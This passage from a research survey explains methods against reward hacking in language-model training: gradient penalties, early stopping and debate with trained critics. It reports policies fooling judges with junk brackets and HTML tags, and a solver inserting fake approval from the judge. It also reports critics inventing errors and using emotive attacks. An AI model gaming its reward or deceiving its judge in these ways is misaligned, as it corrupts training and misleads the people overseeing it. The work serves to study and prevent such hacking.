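The second term is large where a small change in the parameters would change the reward a lot. Suppose two peaks have equal height, and near each one J = 1 − kx²/2 at a distance x from the top. The squared gradient is then k²x². At x = 0.1, it is 0.01 for a flat peak with k = 1 and 100 for a sharp peak with k = 100. The penalty is zero at the exact top of either peak, but noisy training rarely settles there, so the penalty for climbing the sharp peak and staying on it is much larger.

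Calculating the penalty's gradient exactly would require second derivatives. Ackermann and colleagues approximate it by computing ∇J, shifting the parameters slightly in that direction, computing the gradient again on the same responses and comparing the two. In one of their set-ups, a policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

Penalising the gradient favours flat peaks, where similar responses from the policy seldom get very different scores. The argument for trusting flat peaks more is that if the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, a proxy that changes abruptly must be wrong. Suppose two similar responses differ by at most 0.5 in true reward but by more than 3 in proxy reward. Each such pair adds at least 0.22 to the proxy's expected Bradley–Terry loss, compared with the loss of the true reward. The proxy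 can therefore judge a policy more accurately when the policy produces fewer of these pairs.

The proof assumes that responses vary continuously and that the policy is normally distributed, but text is discrete. The assumption about the true reward is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. The case for the method therefore depends mostly on experiments.

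### A check using moving reference points

In one experiment, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty's reference policy with the current policy every 200 steps. According to the formula for π*, each completed round multiplies a response's weight by exp(r/β), so k rounds multiply it by exp(kr/β), the same as a single round with a penalty of β/k. In the toy example, four rounds at β = 4 would produce the same 57% of worthless answers as one round at β = 1.

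The moving reference did much better than a weaker fixed penalty. When a 1-billion-parameter policy was trained with it to summarise Reddit posts, the policy's summaries scored higher than the reference summaries under a gold reward model 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the best fixed penalty. Within each round, the gradient first spiked and then shrank, and the proxy's loss on the policy's current responses fell as the gradient shrank. This supports the link between flatness and accuracy, though the gradient and the loss could also both have fallen because training was converging.

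### Brackets, HTML tags and a small judge

Ackermann and colleagues then used the gradient penalty without a KL penalty. In their experiment on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the reward model's training data and judged the finished policies against reference answers.

| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
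| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty, moving reference | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty beat the fixed KL penalty in all three runs of the full 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline. But in the run with the most accurate reward model, the moving reference did best, at 42.4% against 40.2%.

The clearest case of reward hacking came from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and rated correctness from 1 to 5. The policy also earned smaller rewards for following the required format. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early and then fell. The gradient grew as the policy began to hack the reward by filling its answers with excess brackets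 and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to misrate them.

| Training | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, answer checker | 1.5B policy, answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

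The fall from 37.5% to 1.9% is reward hacking even by the strict definition in *Correlated Proxies*. The gradient penalty prevented it, but the model still learned less from the judge than from the rule-based answer checker. The comparison between the gradient and KL penalties is less reliable, because Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune either penalty's strength on these problems and tried a second learning rate only for the gradient penalty and for training without a penalty. The 1.5-billion-parameter results also come from single runs.

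The gradient penalty made a weak judge more useful. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy did as well with the penalty and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge as it did with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no penalty. The two runs took about the same time, 84 and 88 minutes.

### Flat peaks that are wrong

Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy reward could have flat peaks where the behaviour it rewards is wrong. The penalty might then steer the policy towards reward hacking, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They saw no such peaks in their experiments and knew of no proxy that had them.

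Some of the failures described earlier may not involve sharp reward peaks. If a judge gives high scores to worthless answers that open with "Thought process:" or any of many similar phrases, small changes in the policy would hardly affect the reward. A preference for length raises the reward gradually as answers get longer, without a sharp peak. Nobody seems to have tested the gradient penalty on either failure.

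If every response to a prompt earns the same score, no response has an advantage over the others and the gradient is zero. A policy that has collapsed completely into one accepted symbol therefore incurs no penalty. The method has to act while the policy is still moving towards the exploit, and a monitor that tracks the gradient has to detect the gradient's rise at that stage.

### Stopping instead

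Early stopping leaves the reward and the objective unchanged, but it works only if the developer can tell when quality has peaked. *EvalStop* (2026) compares stopping rules for platforms that run many training jobs at once. Stopping every job at a fixed point saved the most time but ended 64.5% of the healthy runs. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught 38.3% of the runs with reward hacking and ended 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off in both kinds of run. A rule based on held-out evaluations ended 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped had reward hacking.

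Some signals for when to stop training are easier to obtain, such as the self-internalisation gap for rubric rewards. Fu and colleagues found that, under PAR, quality was still high when the training reward levelled off, so a developer could stop there without further evaluation. Developers can also combine early stopping with the other methods, and Ackermann and colleagues used it in all their AlpacaFarm runs.

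| Method | What the developer needs to know in advance |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | How large and how rare the worst reachable errors are |
| χ² penalty | How well proxy and true reward correlate, rare responses included |
| PAR | Above what score further increases stop meaning better answers |
| Gradient penalty | That false peaks are sharper than real ones |
| Early stopping | Which measure of quality the policy won't also learn to fool |

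Developers seldom know the first four, so they try several strengths and keep the one whose policy does best on a trusted evaluation. Ackermann and colleagues chose their AlpacaFarm penalties this way, and *Correlated Proxies* reports results for each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward. Penalties therefore require a trusted evaluation, as early stopping does. If the evaluating judge scored invented refusals highest, the search would select a penalty weak enough for the policy to learn them.

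## A trained critic that argues before a weaker judge

Penalties limit how far a policy can exploit a judge, but they don't make the judge harder to fool. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an attempt to help the judge by giving it an opposing argument to read. A solver proposes a solution to a maths problem, a critic argues against it, and a weaker model judges whether the final answer is correct. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r, so one can gain only if the other loses.

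Training models through debate was proposed in 2018. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already applied the idea to reading comprehension, assigning the debaters opposing answers. The solver in the DeepMind experiment writes its own answer, which made it possible to measure whether the policy itself got better at the task.

### How an opponent could remove false peaks

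With a judge alone, training looks for the answer a that maximises the judge's acceptance J(a). With a critic, it looks for the answer that best survives the most damaging critique c:

judge alone: max over a of J(a)

debate: max over a of (min over c of J(a, c))

The invented acceptance rates below show the intended effect and how it can fail.

| Answer | Judge alone | Critic finds the real flaws | Critic can fool the judge at will |
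|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Training on the first column favours the wrong answer, and training on the second favours the correct one. In the last column, both answers earn the same reward, so the solver learns no preference between them. Debate therefore depends on the judge being easier to persuade of real errors than of invented ones.

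### The set-up

One policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, played both roles under different prompts. The judge was a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so the setup imitates a developer using an older model to train its successor.

The problems were similar to those in the AIME competition. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and r was the share of verdicts that favoured the solver. The solver and the critic could both reason privately before writing text for the judge, but the critic's text was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. The experiment used answer keys only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that used an answer checker as the reward.

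Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. This is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The table shows four imaginary judges of the same 100 answers, 70 of them correct.

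| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the solver | 70 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 76% | 0.39 |
| Fooled by the critic | 14 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 43% | 0.21 |
| Accepts 90% of everything | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 66% | 0.00 |

Plain accuracy would be misleading here because the last judge is right about two-thirds of the time without distinguishing good answers from bad ones at all. The MCC also falls whether the solver or the critic fools the judge, whereas a false-positive rate would miss the cases where the critic does.

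### A slightly higher peak that lasted

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

Debate raised the peak by 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, or 45%. The figures pool three baseline runs and four debate runs, but the answer checker had only one run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

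They consider the results after the peak more important. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy and the MCC declined. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, and the MCC held up for much longer. This stability matters more than two extra points at the peak to a developer who has no answer keys and so can't tell when to stop training.

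The baseline solver learned to write as if the judge or an opponent had already approved its work. It did this in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. In one problem, it had to count the orders in which a secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch. It answered 128 and included made-up remarks from the judge and the critic agreeing with it, and the judge accepted this. The correct answer is 704. The solver had ignored the possibilities that the last letter was already typed or would arrive partway through the afternoon. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training. Solvers trained with debate still took shortcuts, but they didn't learn to impersonate the judge or an opponent.

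The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning would delay reward hacking even if the critic contributed nothing. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, since debate reached a higher peak and then held it for longer than it had taken to get there. A baseline with the same learning rate would be a better test.

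Two other attempts to help the judge did worse than the baseline. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the solver write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and led to a steeper decline.

In another experiment, the researchers used only 20% of the training problems. The policy trained with the answer checker did much better on those problems than on new ones, but the gap in reward was much smaller with the judge. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a few exploitable prompts in a large training set could affect a policy's behaviour well beyond those prompts.

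### A weaker judge and an extra round

A judge that can't solve the problems has to rely more on the debate. To test whether extra rounds would help such a judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to under 50 words. The solver hacked this judge fastest when there was no debate. A critique slowed the decline, and adding the solver's rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the solver's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy under the normal judge with only a critique. In preliminary tests, the normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal.

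The arguments were poor. The critic's arguments included invented quotations from the solver's answer and false claims that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver's replies used bold type and capitals. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when given a rebuttal.

The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. Training overrode this instruction, with or without a critic, and the solver reached a peak accuracy similar to that of normally prompted solvers. This result is reassuring only about instructions in a prompt, which are easier to overcome than a goal learned in earlier training.

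Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang tested a related prediction, that a judge should be harder to fool the further ahead of the policy it is. The results contradicted this. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy fooled a 3-billion judge 3.5 times sooner than a 1.5-billion policy fooled a 7-billion one, although the 3-billion judge was further ahead of its policy. How deeply a policy could fool a judge depended more on how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones at the start. However, only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, so the study provides little evidence about the weaker judges that debate is meant for.

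### The critic learns to fool the judge

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post about the work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that the solver's accuracy then collapsed (last column of the first table). The critic also has a built-in advantage because it can tailor its objection to a finished answer, whereas the solver must prepare for any objection.

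The word limits prevented the collapse, and the results were similar at all three lengths, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. A limit also restricts honest criticism, because a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will hack the judge unless developers restrict the players.

The critic's standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded, because it was rewarded only when the solver lost. Some of its objections were valid. In one case, the solver had calculated a minimum at a value that the variables could never reach, and the critic pointed this out in a few sentences. But in another case, the critic made up an inconsistency in a correct solution, and the judge rejected the objection after checking the algebra.

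To find out what held the critic back, the researchers trained it separately using answer keys. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic could therefore identify errors but had trouble persuading the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or its initial assessments too hard to change.

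Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to let the critic lie, comparing it to a determined defence lawyer. They would deploy the policy only as a solver and discard everything after its first answer. But the solver and critic share weights, so the deployed model would also have learned to bluff. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* found that cheating learned under one prompt carried over to another, so the worry is reasonable. Using separate models would avoid the problem but need twice the memory.

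### Why another group saw more hacking

In a concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, Wells, Velja and others (2026) trained debaters on mathematics. The solver's accuracy rose during training, and with a weak judge it ended higher than without a critic. But the judge got worse, rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to use harsh, emotive language to condemn every solution as incomplete or inadequate. When it had two turns, it agreed with the solver in the first and attacked in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

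| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the policy's starting model |
| Problems | AIME-style, with plenty of room to improve | The easier MATH dataset, which the policy had largely mastered |
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or over 500 words |
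| Judge's accuracy during training | Held up | Fell |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose |

Judge strength explains some of the difference, because the judge's performance declined more slowly when Wells and colleagues used the stronger judge. Their easy problems may also matter, because if most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find and can earn more reward mainly by inventing them. Kenton and colleagues believe the easy problems also led Wells and colleagues to limit the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens, to leave room for improvement. The longer critiques may matter most, since Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of hacking when they didn't limit critique length. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and the published curves of Wells and colleagues come from a single random seed.

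A solver can improve while its judge gets worse. The imaginary judge fooled by the critic, for example, accepts only 20% of correct answers but just 3% of wrong ones, so correct answers are still rewarded more often. Accuracy collapses only when the critic wins so consistently that this difference disappears. A falling MCC is therefore a warning about the reward, and the solver's accuracy has to be measured separately.

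### Does the critic need training?

Training a critic causes much of this trouble, so a fixed critic would be attractive. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics did no better than the judge alone. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using best-of-n in place of training because it takes less compute. For each of 28 problems in coding, abstract puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker model scored the combinations.

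On the coding problems, choosing the solution that the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Showing the judge an ordinary critique prevented the drop, and showing it the most damaging of ten critiques instead made no measurable difference. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on coding and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. The two findings may be compatible, because a solver may need much more optimisation than best-of-n provides before it learns to get past a fixed critic.

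*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when an untrained critic helps a judge. On coding and logic problems, the critic helped in three of five pairs of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers, and the false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test both conditions before training.

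### Tasks without an answer key

A critic can point to a definite error in mathematics, but with an essay or a piece of advice, the judge may find a merely plausible objection as convincing as a sound one. Some of the failures described earlier would probably still be easy to expose. A critic could point out in one sentence that a usage policy is invented, provided the judge believes it, but would have much less to say against a single mention of a goblin.

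One solution is to have something other than the judge settle each objection. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic names one claim in a biography that it thinks is false, and a program checks the claim against Wikipedia. The critic is rewarded if the claim is false and the writer if it is true, so persuasion doesn't help. With an 8-billion-parameter writer, the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks, while an ordinary reward model reached 72.3%. The method works for open-ended writing, but only for faults that an outside source can confirm, which excludes faults such as dullness.

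The evidence is mixed when the judge has to decide for itself. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single advocate didn't help them. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be chance. The questions had right answers and the debaters weren't trained to debate, so a policy under training could well find arguments that mislead judges more.

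*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows theoretically that small amounts of noise in the judge's feedback can disproportionately reduce what the models learn. It also finds that having debaters compete can work less well than having them cooperate.

None of these later studies trained a policy through debate on a task without checkable answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope to extend the method to such tasks. They suggest training a smaller policy and judge, and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for ground truth. A similar safeguard failed to catch the invented refusals that Liu and colleagues found.
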